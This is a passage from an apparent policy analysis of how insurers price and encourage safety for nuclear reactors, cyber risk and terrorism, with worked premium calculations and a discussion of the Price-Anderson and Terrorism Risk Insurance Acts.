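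Chernick and colleagues doubted that the charge for uncertainty was large. The most ANI could lose on one accident in 1980, under its property and liability policies combined, was $460 million. Foreign reinsurers would have paid half, and the rest was only about 4% of a year's profits for the American insurers that Chernick's group considered. But the group also wrote that no theory could predict how much extra an insurer would charge for such a risk, so nobody can subtract the right amount from the premium.

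ANI eventually refunded 49.6% of the premiums it collected in 1981. After expenses, this left about $20 of every $100 for losses, instead of $70, which lowers the implied rate to between 1 in 950 and 1 in 1,210. But the insurers kept the interest on the money for ten years. Discounted at 10% a year, the refund was worth only $19 in 1981 for every $100 of premium, which raises the implied rate to between 1 in 380 and 1 in 490. In 1973, Herbert Denenberg used the price of the last million dollars of cover to estimate a rate of 1 in 1,700. Chernick and colleagues rejected his method because operators had to buy the full amount, so the price of the last million might not mean anything.

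The comparison with the Rasmussen report has two further problems. The two numbers describe different events, since large liability claims and core melts can each occur without the other. The premiums also date from two years after Three Mile Island. By then, American light-water reactors, the common commercial type, had had one such accident in 517 reactor-years, or in 416 if small early plants are excluded. Anyone could have reached the figure of roughly 1 in 400 by counting, so it was hardly a successful forecast.

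In the insurers' favor, Arceneaux and colleagues say premiums rose only modestly after the accident, so the earlier premiums probably implied a similar rate. Denenberg's figure, from six years before the accident, is also about 12 times as pessimistic as the Rasmussen report's. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one accident in the first 517 reactor-years was less than 3%.

However, the later record fits neither estimate. By the end of 2018, American reactors had operated for at least another 2,700 reactor-years. At a constant rate of 1 in 400, they should have had about seven more major accidents, but they had none that led to liability claims. Reactors may have become much safer after 1979, or the insurers may have been too pessimistic from the start. The insurers' estimate was probably closer than the government's to the failure rate of early reactors, but nobody can tell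 how much of that was judgment and how much was a wide margin for uncertainty. An insurer can also estimate the industry's average risk correctly without knowing how much a particular precaution reduces the risk at a given plant.

### Learning from near misses

The NRC also estimates the risk of rare accidents by examining mishaps at working plants. Its Accident Sequence Precursor Program calculates how much each mishap raised the probability of damage to the reactor core. A mishap that disables several safeguards is rated as riskier than one that disables a single safeguard, even if both end harmlessly.

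Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power, and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The second one works, and the reactor stays cool. According to the NRC's model of the plant, the second generator had a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the staff would then have had a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring cooling in time. The storm therefore brought a 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000, chance of core damage. Now suppose that plants report ten events like this in 1,000 reactor-years, along with 300 milder ones that each carried a chance of 1 in 10,000. The expected number of accidents is

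10 × 1/1,000 + 300 × 1/10,000 = 0.04.

This is one accident in 25,000 reactor-years, estimated without a single accident having occurred.

The estimate depends heavily on the model. A shared design flaw or a flood could disable both generators. If the second generator has a 1 in 5 chance of failing once the first has failed, each of the ten serious events carried a 1 in 100 chance of core damage, and the estimate rises to about one accident in 7,700 reactor-years. The method also misses any accident that starts in a way nobody has thought to model.

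The real program found that six of its eight categories of precursor became less common over the decade to 2020, while the other two stayed level. Arceneaux and colleagues take this as a sign that reactors are becoming safer. The NRC has models covering every operating reactor, so an insurer could in principle use precursors to rate individual plants that have never had a claim. But if premiums rose steeply after each near miss, operators would have a reason to play down near misses, much as employers do with injuries. The insurer would need inspectors who could find the events without the operator's help.

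### Does the cap make operators careless?

The objection that the liability cap is a subsidy has some merit, since operators get the revenue from their reactors without paying for the worst harm they could do. Suppose an accident would cost the public $50 billion, and a precaution lowers its yearly probability at one plant by 1 in 100,000. The precaution prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year, divided as follows.

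| Who would bear the loss | Share of the $50 billion | Yearly value of the precaution to them |
|---|---|---|
| The insurers' pool | $0.5 billion | $5,000 |
| The operators of all 95 reactors | $15.8 billion | $158,000 |
| Victims and taxpayers | $33.7 billion | $337,000 |

Even if ANI passed on the full $5,000 as a discount, the owner of a single reactor would gain less than $7,000 a year, including its own share of the second layer. The cap accounts for about two-thirds of the shortfall, and dividing the second layer equally accounts for most of the rest. If Congress doubled that layer without changing how operators share it, the owner's incentive would grow by less than $2,000.

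Soon after INPO opened, Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* proposed repealing Price-Anderson and abolishing the NRC so that insurers and an industry standards body could take over. Repeal would expose wealthy operators to larger losses. An owner with $3 billion of assets and no insurance would value the precaution at $30,000 a year, over four times as much as under the act but only 6% of its value to the public. Many owners would have less to lose. Because limited liability companies own some reactors, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined those companies' coverage in *Nuclear Regulation*. Victims generally cannot pursue such a company's parent for damages the company cannot pay. After repeal, they would also lose the $16 billion that the act guarantees and have to share whatever the owner had left.

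The cap applies only to harm to the public, so an owner can still lose its plant. At Three Mile Island, insurers paid their $300 million maximum for the property loss, over four times what they paid for liability claims and legal costs. Owners have a strong reason to avoid a meltdown, although property insurance weakens it. But the value of the plant gives them no reason to pay for a stronger containment building or a better evacuation plan, which would mainly protect people outside the plant. For those precautions, the public depends mostly on the NRC's rules.

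## Cyber insurance: rating security when losses arrive together

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacked, infected or failed computer systems. It covers the policyholder's own losses, such as income lost while its computers are down, and losses to outsiders, such as customers whose personal data it failed to protect. Cyber insurers see incidents all the time, while reactor insurers have had only one serious accident to learn from. But attackers keep changing their methods, and a single attack can hit thousands of policyholders at once.

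### The hope that insurers would spread good security

In 1997 the insurer AIG began selling an internet liability policy that cost 25% less for companies with a certificate from the National Computer Security Association, according to the book-summary service getAbstract. Four years later, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that insurers would give discounts to companies that replaced an insecure version of Windows with a more secure version of Linux. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, point out that such predictions came before anyone had evidence for them.

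In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited about 60 insurers, risk managers, computer experts, academics and officials to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The department's report on the meeting, *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012), describes the hope that insurers would spread good practice by basing premiums on how well each customer protected itself. Insurers also seemed able to adapt faster than the government, because they renewed policies every year, while a regulation could take many years to pass.

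Fire insurance was one model for cyber insurance. Jason Averill, a federal fire-safety engineer, told the workshop that American records list the item that ignited first in each fire. The pattern is stable from year to year, which helps engineers choose precautions and insurers price them. But only about 7% of fires were arson, whereas nearly all cyber incidents involve an attacker. Once companies adopt a precaution, attackers can look for another way in, so a discount that is the right size this year may be too large next year.

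Insurers had the most success pricing coverage for data breaches. A California law of 2002 made companies notify people whose personal information had leaked, and insurers could use the notices to set premiums. Companies did not have to report most other attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations.

### From a questionnaire to a premium

In the United States, many insurers have to file their policies and pricing formulas with state regulators. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017, and found 69 different pricing formulas. Nineteen charged a flat rate, though four of these varied it by broad hazard group. Another 11 adjusted a base rate for factors such as industry, policy limit and past claims. The other 39 also used answers to questions about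 security.

The simplest flat rates are based on an expected loss. One insurer estimated a small business's yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20% and the average cost at $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It set the premium at $153, leaving 35% of the premium as loading. A small business pays that price regardless of its security.

The more elaborate formulas multiply a base rate by a series of factors. The table gives examples from insurers' filings, taken from slides in which Romanosky and colleagues described an earlier, smaller sample.

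| What the insurer considers | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's assets, which set the base rate | $5,000 for up to $100 million | $45,000 for up to $100 billion |
| Policy limit | × 1.00 for $1 million | × 8.93 for $25 million |
| Industry | × 0.85 for builders and accountants | × 1.20 for health care and schools |
| Written security policy | × 0.80 | × 1.20 |

On these figures, a health care company with $200 million in assets would pay a base rate of $7,000. Multiplying this by 4.786 for $10 million of cover and by 1.20 for the industry gives a premium of about $40,200. The factor for a written security policy could then lower the premium to $32,200 or raise it to $48,200. This factor depends only on whether the company has such a policy and whether it reviews the policy every year, so a company could save the $16,000 difference with a document that its staff ignore.

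Other security factors can add to this one. A formula from a Californian insurer has separate factors for security infrastructure, governance, payment card controls and media controls. If each could range from 0.80 to 1.20, the worst-rated company would, on paper, pay about five times as much as the best.

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff think that in practice it rarely does. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they write that most insurers base the price on a company's revenue and industry because they cannot assess its security well. The filings do not entirely support this, since 39 of the 69 formulas took some account of security. However, a filing gives the range within which an underwriter may adjust a price, not the adjustments underwriters make. The filings also leave out the "surplus lines" market, where insurers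 do not have to file their formulas.

### Discounts based on guesses

Few of the insurers in the study knew the average loss, let alone how much a given precaution would reduce it. In 56 of the filings, the insurer explained to the regulator how it set its prices. Some had used published surveys, some had copied competitors, and some seem to have guessed. One had based its trend in losses on ten years of insurance for fiduciaries, such as people who run pension plans, because those policies had similar limits. Another admitted that it had had no claims in three years.

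Estimates for the whole industry were not much better. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) cites reports that put worldwide premiums at about $2 billion in 2015 and claims at about $1.5 billion, which implies a loss ratio of 75%. But the claims figure seems to be extrapolated from 132 claims worth $75.5 million, supposedly about 5% of the total. The loss ratio would be 94% if their true share were 4%, and 54% if it were 7%.

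The questionnaires were also a weak guide to security. Romanosky and colleagues found 34 different ones, with a median of 26 questions. Most covered in detail the kinds of data a company held, such as credit card numbers and medical records, but few covered its computer systems in much depth. Only one included a question about how much the company spent on security. Even an honest answer can mislead, because a company can truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and still have old accounts that need only a password.

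Large companies often don't fill in a questionnaire. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market and learned that brokers push for a meeting or a phone call instead, which leaves some questions unanswered.

Aten and Carr (2022), in *Cyber insurance pricing shouldn't be a secret*, a post for the insurer Coalition, argue that accurate pricing requires a review of a company's security controls and technology, as well as its revenue, industry and past losses. An insurer can check some of this by scanning the company's internet-facing computers from outside, but a scan cannot show whether anyone has tested the backups. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, concludes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never built the means to verify such things.

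### The arithmetic of correlated losses

Suppose an insurer sells *n* equal policies. The yearly loss on each has a standard deviation of σ, and the losses on any two policies have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one customer's loss tells the insurer nothing about another's. If ρ is 1, they all rise and fall together. The variance of the average loss per policy adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

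variance = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] ÷ *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*].

As the insurer sells more policies, the second term shrinks toward zero, but the first term stays at ρ. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss as a percentage of σ.

| Number of policies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 33% | 44% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 10% | 32% |
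| 100,000 | 0.3% | 10% | 32% |

If the correlation between customers' losses is only 0.1, the average loss per customer varies about as much for an insurer with 1,000 customers as for one with ten customers whose losses are independent. Growing to 100,000 customers barely reduces that variation.

Suppose that each of 1,000 customers has a 2% yearly chance of losing $1 million, so the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $35 million less than once in a thousand years, so the insurer needs about $15 million of capital on top of its expected claims. If investors want an extra 10% a year for putting that money at risk, this adds $1,500 to each customer's annual premium.

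Now suppose that separate attacks on individual customers cause only 12 of the 20 expected losses. The rest come from a shared supplier, such as a cloud computing company, which fails about once in 30 years and harms a quarter of the customers when it does. This gives a correlation of about 0.1. In most years the insurer pays around $12 million, but in a year when the supplier fails it pays about $260 million. To survive that year, the insurer needs about $240 million of extra capital, which costs each customer $24,000.

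| Per customer | Independent losses | Shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Charge for capital | $1,500 | $24,000 |
| Premium before expenses | $21,500 | $44,000 |
| Saving if the customer halves its risk of a separate attack | $10,000 (47%) | $6,000 (14%) |

The customer with the shared supplier pays twice as much and gets a smaller discount for the same precaution. Better security halves the $12,000 of expected claims from separate attacks but doesn't reduce the risk from the supplier, so the premium still includes the other $8,000 and the full charge for capital.

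In theory, the insurer should offer its largest discount to a customer that avoids the shared supplier. That customer would save the insurer up to $32,000 a year, far more than one that only improves its own security. But the insurer has to know which suppliers each customer depends on, and one of the Lloyd's underwriters said a company could buy cover without naming them. Even if the insurer knew, a customer might have few alternatives, because most businesses rely on the same few operating systems and cloud companies.

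### Low limits, exclusions and a government backstop

The insurer in the example can protect itself most quickly by selling less cover. If it cuts the limit from $1 million to $250,000, the supplier's failure costs it about $65 million instead of $260 million. According to Böhme and colleagues, reinsurers stopped covering cyber risk altogether in the early 2000s because they feared a "cyber hurricane". One reason for the fear was that insurers had received so few claims, which they took as a sign that losses were building up. At the 2012 workshop, the computer scientist Tyler Moore said limits were typically between $1 million and $50 million, although a broker there said large clients could get $100 million or more.

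An insurer pays for less of the harm under a low coverage limit, so it can afford less of a discount for a precaution. But a solvent policyholder then bears more of the loss itself, as with a deductible, and so has more reason to prevent it. Woods and Moore think discounts may therefore add little, since a sensible company would already have bought any security measure worth its price.

Their argument overlooks harm to outsiders, as they acknowledge. Hackers often use one company's computers to attack another, so a company that secures its own systems also protects others. An insurer that covers many of those companies could reward this protection, much as car insurers give discounts for Lojack. None of the nine underwriters mentioned this possibility.

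Insurers also exclude events they fear could hit everyone. More than half of the policies Romanosky and colleagues examined excluded war, military action or terrorism, and many insurers now exclude attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, one insurer refused to pay a claim, arguing that the attack was an act of war. The claim was made under a property policy, but cyber policies contained similar exclusions.

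Such an exclusion does little for security, because payment depends on who the attacker was and not on how careful the customer was. The attacker's identity may also be impossible to prove. Insurers could instead refuse to pay customers who leave known security flaws unrepaired, but Woods and Moore found that such terms are strangely rare. They describe one case in which Columbia Casualty denied a claim from Cottage Health, partly because the health care company was using factory-default settings after saying otherwise on its insurance application. The industry's usual reaction was that Cottage Health should have negotiated those terms out of its contract.

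The third response is to ask the government to pay for the worst losses. Participants in the 2012 workshop suggested a federal reinsurer modeled on the one for terrorism, and insurers have asked for a backstop several times since. In the example, a government promise to pay all claims above $35 million would remove most of the $24,000 charge for capital. Halving the risk of separate attacks would still save only $6,000, but from a smaller premium, so the percentage saved would be larger. Schwarcz and Wolff say it is unclear which events the government would count as catastrophic or what it would want from insurers in return. It could, for instance, require insurers to find out which suppliers their customers share.

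### Ransomware and the swing in prices

In 2019 and 2020, insurers received far more claims than they expected for ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's files until the company pays the attacker. In response, they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) recount in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Total premiums in the American market, excluding surplus lines, more than doubled between 2019 and 2021 to $4.6 billion, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023). Some of that growth presumably came from new customers rather than higher prices.

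Swings of this size can be much larger than the reward for good security. If the $40,200 premium of the health care company in the earlier example tripled, the company would pay an extra $80,400. The best rating for its security policy would have saved it $8,000 before the increase and $24,000 afterward. Its managers would see a much higher bill with or without that rating, and could easily conclude that their efforts made little difference.

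Prices later fell again. Guidewire's *Underwriters Facing Constant Recalibration in the Cyber Risk Space Could Turn Challenge into Competitive Advantage* reports that rates were declining even though claims were rising, because more insurers had entered the market. In London, the number of insurers selling cyber cover had risen from 25 to 45 in five years. Guidewire sells software to insurers, so it has an interest in describing their pricing as difficult, but its account fits a familiar pattern in which competition as well as risk sets the price.

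### Discounts or conditions?

The Lloyd's underwriters gave discounts for their overall impression of a company's security, but they could not say what any single measure was worth. One said that keeping good records of computer activity would not earn even 10% off. Woods and Moore also cite interviews with insurance professionals in Sweden, which suggested that security measures did lead to discounts there, though some insurers did not give them in practice. They conclude that most measures cost far more than they save in premiums, and compare the discounts to cheap cinema tickets for students, which hardly persuade anyone to enroll.

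Insurers can also refuse to sell cover, which is a stronger tool. According to hyperexponential's *Cyber Insurance Pricing Guide*, most now refuse companies that lack multi-factor authentication, offline backups and software that detects intruders on individual machines, whereas these measures used to earn a lower price. hyperexponential sells pricing software and gives no count of policies, but the change is plausible because questions about two-factor authentication were fairly uncommon in the questionnaires from 2007 to 2017.

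Making a security measure a condition of cover can work when a premium discount would not. Suppose multi-factor authentication would cost the health care company $30,000 a year. A discount of $8,000 won't persuade it to pay that. But if no insurer will cover it without the measure, and its lenders or clients insist on cover, it will probably spend the $30,000. This could happen even with a flat premium, in which case any improvement in security would be due to the threat of refusal, as with the construction firms in California that risked losing contracts because of a poor injury record.

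It is unclear how many companies have adopted these measures because of insurers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says multi-factor authentication became standard because insurers were nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s. But insurers seldom asked about it in their questionnaires then, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Companies also had other reasons to adopt it, such as the ransomware attacks that had alarmed the insurers.

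Conditions also have weaknesses that a well-designed discount would avoid. A company that meets the minimum gains nothing by doing more. It can also shop around, and brokers tend to send applicants to the insurers that ask the fewest questions. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more by negotiating broad cover with few obligations than by getting a client a lower price in return for stricter ones. Several of the underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed wanted insurance to become scarcer so that they could make tougher demands. Ransomware gave them that opportunity, but returning competition may make tougher demands harder to impose again.

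Credit card companies avoided this problem by writing a joint security standard for merchants. They can fine merchants that break it or stop them from accepting cards, and merchants cannot switch to a more lenient competitor. Insurers that coordinated in this way would probably violate competition law. The card companies' standard has also been only partly effective. After nearly every large theft of card data, investigators have found that the merchant was not complying with it.

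A condition that every insurer imposes may also make losses more correlated. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The affected customers were running the software to detect intruders, a measure on hyperexponential's list. An insurer assessing each customer separately would have counted the software in that customer's favor.

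### What insurers could learn from claims

An insurer could learn which conditions are worth imposing by comparing the losses of customers with different defenses. *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments* (Woods and Simpson, 2018) simulates this process. In its model, four companies face the same 25 possible weaknesses and do not know how much each would cost an attacker to exploit. Each company guards some of them, and the attacker exploits the cheapest unguarded weakness if the attack would be profitable.

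An attack on one company reveals a weakness that the others share, so an insurer that passes on the information lets them guard against it before they are attacked. Sharing the information raised the companies' net revenue, especially when they had spent little on security or were very uncertain about the threats. But the companies benefited only if their defenses differed. If all four guard the same weaknesses, the attacker hits them all in the same place, and none gets a warning from another's loss.

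The simulation assumes that the insurer can choose each customer's defenses and knows which were in place when an attack succeeded. Real insurers often lack that knowledge. Woods and Moore cite a study of 70 cyber claims by Axon and colleagues, but they report only that the most common costs were for lawyers, not whether customers with a given precaution had fewer losses. The car insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study, by contrast, could check its driving scores against thousands of crashes.

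### Legal protection in place of security

The prominence of lawyers in those claims helps explain the missing data. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study put the average breached company's legal costs at $1.07 million, investigation at $990,000 and notifying the people affected at $170,000. An insurer that covers these costs can reduce its claims by preventing breaches or by making lawsuits cheaper. It has more control over the lawsuits, because it can appoint a lawyer the day after a breach but may not know which security measure would have prevented it.

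Schwarcz and Wolff describe how the insurer brings a lawyer into the investigation early, so that the company can keep what it finds from people who sue. The lawyer sometimes does not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because a written statement that the company had failed to encrypt its files would help the plaintiffs. The insurer then pays less in settlements, and its loss ratio falls. But the same number of people have had their data stolen, and they may receive less compensation. The company also has less reason to fix the problem, and the insurer lacks the information it would need to reward a customer that did.

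Some help after an attack does prevent harm, as when a specialist restores a hospital's computers in two days instead of ten. All nine underwriters told Woods and Moore that their services after an incident reduce losses, and Woods and Moore call these services the success story of cyber insurance. But the underwriters were describing their own product, and "losses" to an insurer means the costs it covers. Woods and Moore also see a conflict of interest when the insurer chooses who provides the help. For example, a frank public statement might persuade a regulator to reduce a fine the insurer would have to pay, but damage the insured company's reputation, which the policy does not cover.

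Counting attacks without relying on insurance claims would help distinguish better security from better legal defense. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff think such reporting could have started 20 years earlier if officials had not expected insurers to collect the data. They cite the record of cyber insurance as a warning against relying on insurance to make AI safe.

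## Terrorism after 9/11: pricing without a loss history

Terrorism insurers, like cyber insurers, have to predict what people will do to get past the customer's defenses, but terrorism insurers in the United States have had very few claims to learn from since 2001. Before the 9/11 attacks, standard commercial policies covered terrorism, as Hemenway recounts in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (2026), and insurers did not charge separately for it.

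The attacks of September 11 cost insurers about $32.5 billion (roughly $59 billion in 2024 dollars). Reinsurers bore about two-thirds of that, according to the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers and insurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. They could not exclude it from workers' compensation, because state law requires those policies to cover terrorism and sets no limit on what the insurer may have to pay.

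Before the attacks, O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterward, insurers offered it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. As a share of the limit, the premium rose 276-fold, from about 0.017% to 4.6%. If every attack led to a claim for the full limit, the old price would have been fair for one attack in 6,000 years and the new price for one in 22 years. Nobody had evidence that an attack on O'Hare had become 276 times more likely. The insurers had lost much of their reinsurance and no longer trusted their own estimates, so the new price mostly reflected their fear of another huge loss. Airport security did improve afterward, but the federal government took over passenger screening at the same time, so the premium explains little of the improvement.

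### Building a model from targets and weapons

In 2002, three firms that simulated hurricanes and earthquakes for insurers (AIR Worldwide, EQECAT and RMS) released catastrophe models for terrorism. Hurricane models draw on a century of storm records, but the terrorism models had to rely on judgment.

The modelers first listed possible targets, such as skyscrapers, airports, stadiums and government buildings. They then listed weapons, from car bombs and hijacked aircraft to anthrax and nuclear devices. Each plausible pairing of a weapon with a target became an event in the model.

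Next, the modelers simulated the damage from each event. For a bomb, the model calculates the blast pressure at every nearby building, then uses the building's height and construction to estimate repair costs and casualties. It then applies the terms of each insurance policy to calculate what the insurer would pay.

Engineers can check much of the estimated damage from a bomb against decades of military explosives tests and measurements from real bombings. A standard rule is that the distance at which a bomb produces a given peak pressure grows with the cube root of the charge, so a bomb eight times as large produces the same pressure twice as far away. Estimates are less reliable for anthrax or a radioactive release, where the loss depends on the wind and on how long the authorities keep people out.

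The model also needs an estimate of how often each event will happen. The firms asked specialists, many of them former intelligence, military or police officials, how many attacks to expect, with what weapons and against what kinds of target. This is called expert elicitation. In one common form, the Delphi method, the experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own.

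The result depends on how the modeler combines the experts' estimates. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a large truck bomb in an American city at 1 in 50, 1 in 20, 1 in 10, 1 in 5 and 1 in 2. The median is 10%, but the average is 17.4% because the highest estimate raises it. If such a bomb would cost insurers $2 billion, the expected yearly loss is $200 million using the median and $348 million using the average. Some modelers give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers, though an expert who knows the history of terrorism well may still be wrong about the next ten years.

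The last step is to spread the attacks across targets. Unlike hurricanes, attackers may avoid well-guarded buildings. RMS in particular modeled this with game theory. In its model, attackers compare the damage they could do at each target with their chance of succeeding there. When one target gets better protection, the model moves some of the attacks to easier ones.

Running the model through many thousands of simulated years gives an average yearly loss, on which an insurer can base a premium. It also gives the chance of a loss large enough to bankrupt the insurer.

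### What nobody can check

Two models with the same estimate of the damage from a truck bomb can still produce premiums ten times apart if the assumed number of attacks is ten times higher in one than in the other. A long period without attacks does little to settle which is right. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, excluding captives (insurers that companies own to cover themselves). This is about $2.8 billion a year, enough to pay for a loss the size of September 11 roughly every 21 years, ignoring inflation, expenses and the government's share of the losses.

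If attacks on that scale came once every 21 years on average, the chance of having none in those 23 years would be about 33%. If they came once a century, it would be about 79%. An attack-free period of that length is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely under the lower rate. That record is even weaker evidence about a single building, where an owner who wants a discount for security needs an estimate of how much the security reduces that building's risk.

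Insurers can get some use from the damage half of a model alone. They can estimate what a truck bomb at a certain street corner would cost them, then sell less cover nearby if the loss would be too high. The Treasury similarly asks insurers what a specified attack would cost them, using a scenario set in Newark for 2025 and one in Ashburn for 2026. These exercises don't require an estimate of how often attacks happen. They show an insurer how much it could lose, but not what to charge. The Federal Insurance Office is still working with the National Science Foundation on a research center to improve terrorism modeling, more than 20 years after the first models appeared.

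### A backstop with no premium

Congress feared that builders and property buyers could not go ahead without terrorism cover, so it passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on much the same terms as their cover for other losses. In return, the government pays part of the insurers' losses from a large attack. The act does not set the price of the cover or require customers to buy it.

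The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, certifies the event as an act of terrorism. The table gives the terms for 2026.

| Term | Present amount |
|---|---|
| Smallest loss that the Secretary can certify | $5 million |
| Trigger (industry losses in a year before the government pays anything) | $200 million |
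| Each insurer's deductible | 20% of its premiums in the eligible kinds of insurance the year before |
| Government's share of losses above the deductible | 80% |
| Cap on total insured losses in a year | $100 billion |

Suppose an insurer earned $2 billion in eligible premiums last year and an attack costs it $1.4 billion. The insurer pays a deductible of $400 million and 20% of the remaining $1 billion, or $600 million in all. The government pays $800 million.

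The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this promise. It recovers the money afterward through a surcharge on commercial policies. If the industry's own payments are below a set amount ($58.7 billion for 2026), the Treasury must collect 140% of what it spent. In the example, it would collect $1.12 billion, which is a surcharge of about 0.34% when spread over one year of eligible premiums at the 2025 level.

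Every business with an eligible policy pays the surcharge, even if it declined terrorism cover. A company that guarded its building well pays at the same rate as one that left a loading bay open to the attackers. As with the nuclear operators' second layer of cover, dividing the cost this way gives each company almost no reason to prevent the loss. Sharing the cost is even less likely to improve safety here, because the surcharge falls on businesses across the whole country, which have no practical way to inspect each other.

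The federal share also weakens the insurer's reason to reward precautions. Suppose barriers around one building would cut the insurer's loss in that $1.4 billion attack by $200 million, and such an attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000. The barriers would prevent $40,000 of expected loss a year. Because the insurer is above its deductible, it would save only 20% of this, so the largest yearly discount it could justify is $8,000. The federal share doesn't weaken the incentive for smaller attacks that stay within the deductible, because the insurer bears the whole loss.

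Congress has reduced this distortion over time, though mainly to protect taxpayers. The original program had no trigger, but Congress set one at $50 million for 2006 and raised it in steps to $200 million by 2020. Insurers' deductibles have grown along with premiums and now total nearly $60 billion, about the cost of September 11 in 2024 dollars. If a loss of that size fell on insurers in proportion to their premiums, the government would pay almost nothing. But a real attack would hit a few insurers much harder than the rest, and those insurers would still collect from the government.

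The program expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026, the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034. Under the House bill, the smallest loss that the Secretary can certify would rise to $10 million starting in 2029, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). The bill would also require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it had begun considering an event for certification. The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on September 28, Hemenway reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026). The Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would change the timing of the surcharges.

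The two bills differ on key thresholds, according to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026), and at the end of September the House and Senate still had to agree on one version. Delay itself can harm policyholders. A policyholders' group told the Treasury that when earlier renewals ran into a program's final year, some insurers wrote policies under which terrorism cover would lapse with the act.

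No attack has ever led to a federal payment under the program, so no one knows how quickly it would pay or what the Secretary would certify in a disputed case.

### What building owners pay

Most American terrorism cover is "embedded" in a policy that also covers fire and other risks. In 2025, policies accounting for about 31% of premiums included it at no extra charge. Where insurers did charge, the average charge in recent years ranged from 2.3% to 2.8% of the policy's premium. The broker Aon told the Treasury that the price of property terrorism cover had fallen by about 80% since the program began.

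Some owners buy a standalone policy, which covers only terrorism. They often own prominent buildings, and their ordinary insurer charges too much or offers too little cover. Standalone policies that qualify for the federal program cost an average of $554 per $1 million of cover in 2025, compared with $27 for terrorism cover embedded in a broader policy.

At those averages, the owner of a $200 million office tower would pay $5,400 a year for embedded terrorism cover or $110,800 for a standalone policy. If vehicle barriers cost the owner $15,000 a year, a 14% discount on the standalone policy would save enough to pay for them, but even free embedded cover would not. A rated premium could therefore change decisions only at the few sites that insurers already consider dangerous. Standalone policies made up no more than about 1% of the property cover in the program in 2025.

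Many owners, especially of large properties, buy no terrorism cover. About 27% of policies included it in 2003 and roughly 60% by 2006. In 2025 the figure was 76%, but those policies accounted for only 41% of total property limits, down from 51% a year earlier. An owner without cover has the full financial incentive to prevent damage, unless they expect government help after an attack. Trout calls the carelessness this expectation produces "charity hazard".

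### Location or precautions?

American prices for terrorism coverage vary somewhat by location. In 2025 the charge was 1% to 1.5% of the policy premium in the cheapest states and 3% or more in the most expensive. It also varied by industry and type of insurance.

Politics has kept prices from fully reflecting even location. The Insurance Services Office, which proposes rates that many insurers use, first planned a rate of about 10 cents per $100 of property in the riskiest parts of New York, Chicago, Washington and San Francisco. According to the economists Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan, some state regulators objected that businesses would move away, and the office cut the rate to slightly more than 3 cents, which the modelers no longer thought matched the risk.

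An owner can't easily respond to a price based on location. A company could put its next office in a suburb, which would reduce the property at risk downtown, but few would do so to save 2% or 3% of an insurance bill. A discount for guards or barriers would reward precautions at the existing site, but there is little sign that American insurers offer discounts large enough to matter. An underwriter may well consider security when pricing a stadium or a famous tower. The Treasury's figures don't show how often this happens, because the data required by the act cover prices, locations and uptake but not owners' precautions.

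The Federal Insurance Office calls the federal terrorism insurance program effective, meaning that cover is available and affordable. Congress requires the office to answer six questions, but none is about whether insured buildings became safer. No study appears to show that they did. There has been no certified attack since 2002, so researchers cannot compare losses at protected and unprotected buildings. They could compare security spending at similar insured and uninsured sites, but they would have to account for selection, because owners who fear an attack are more likely to buy both guards and insurance.

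### Britain charges in advance

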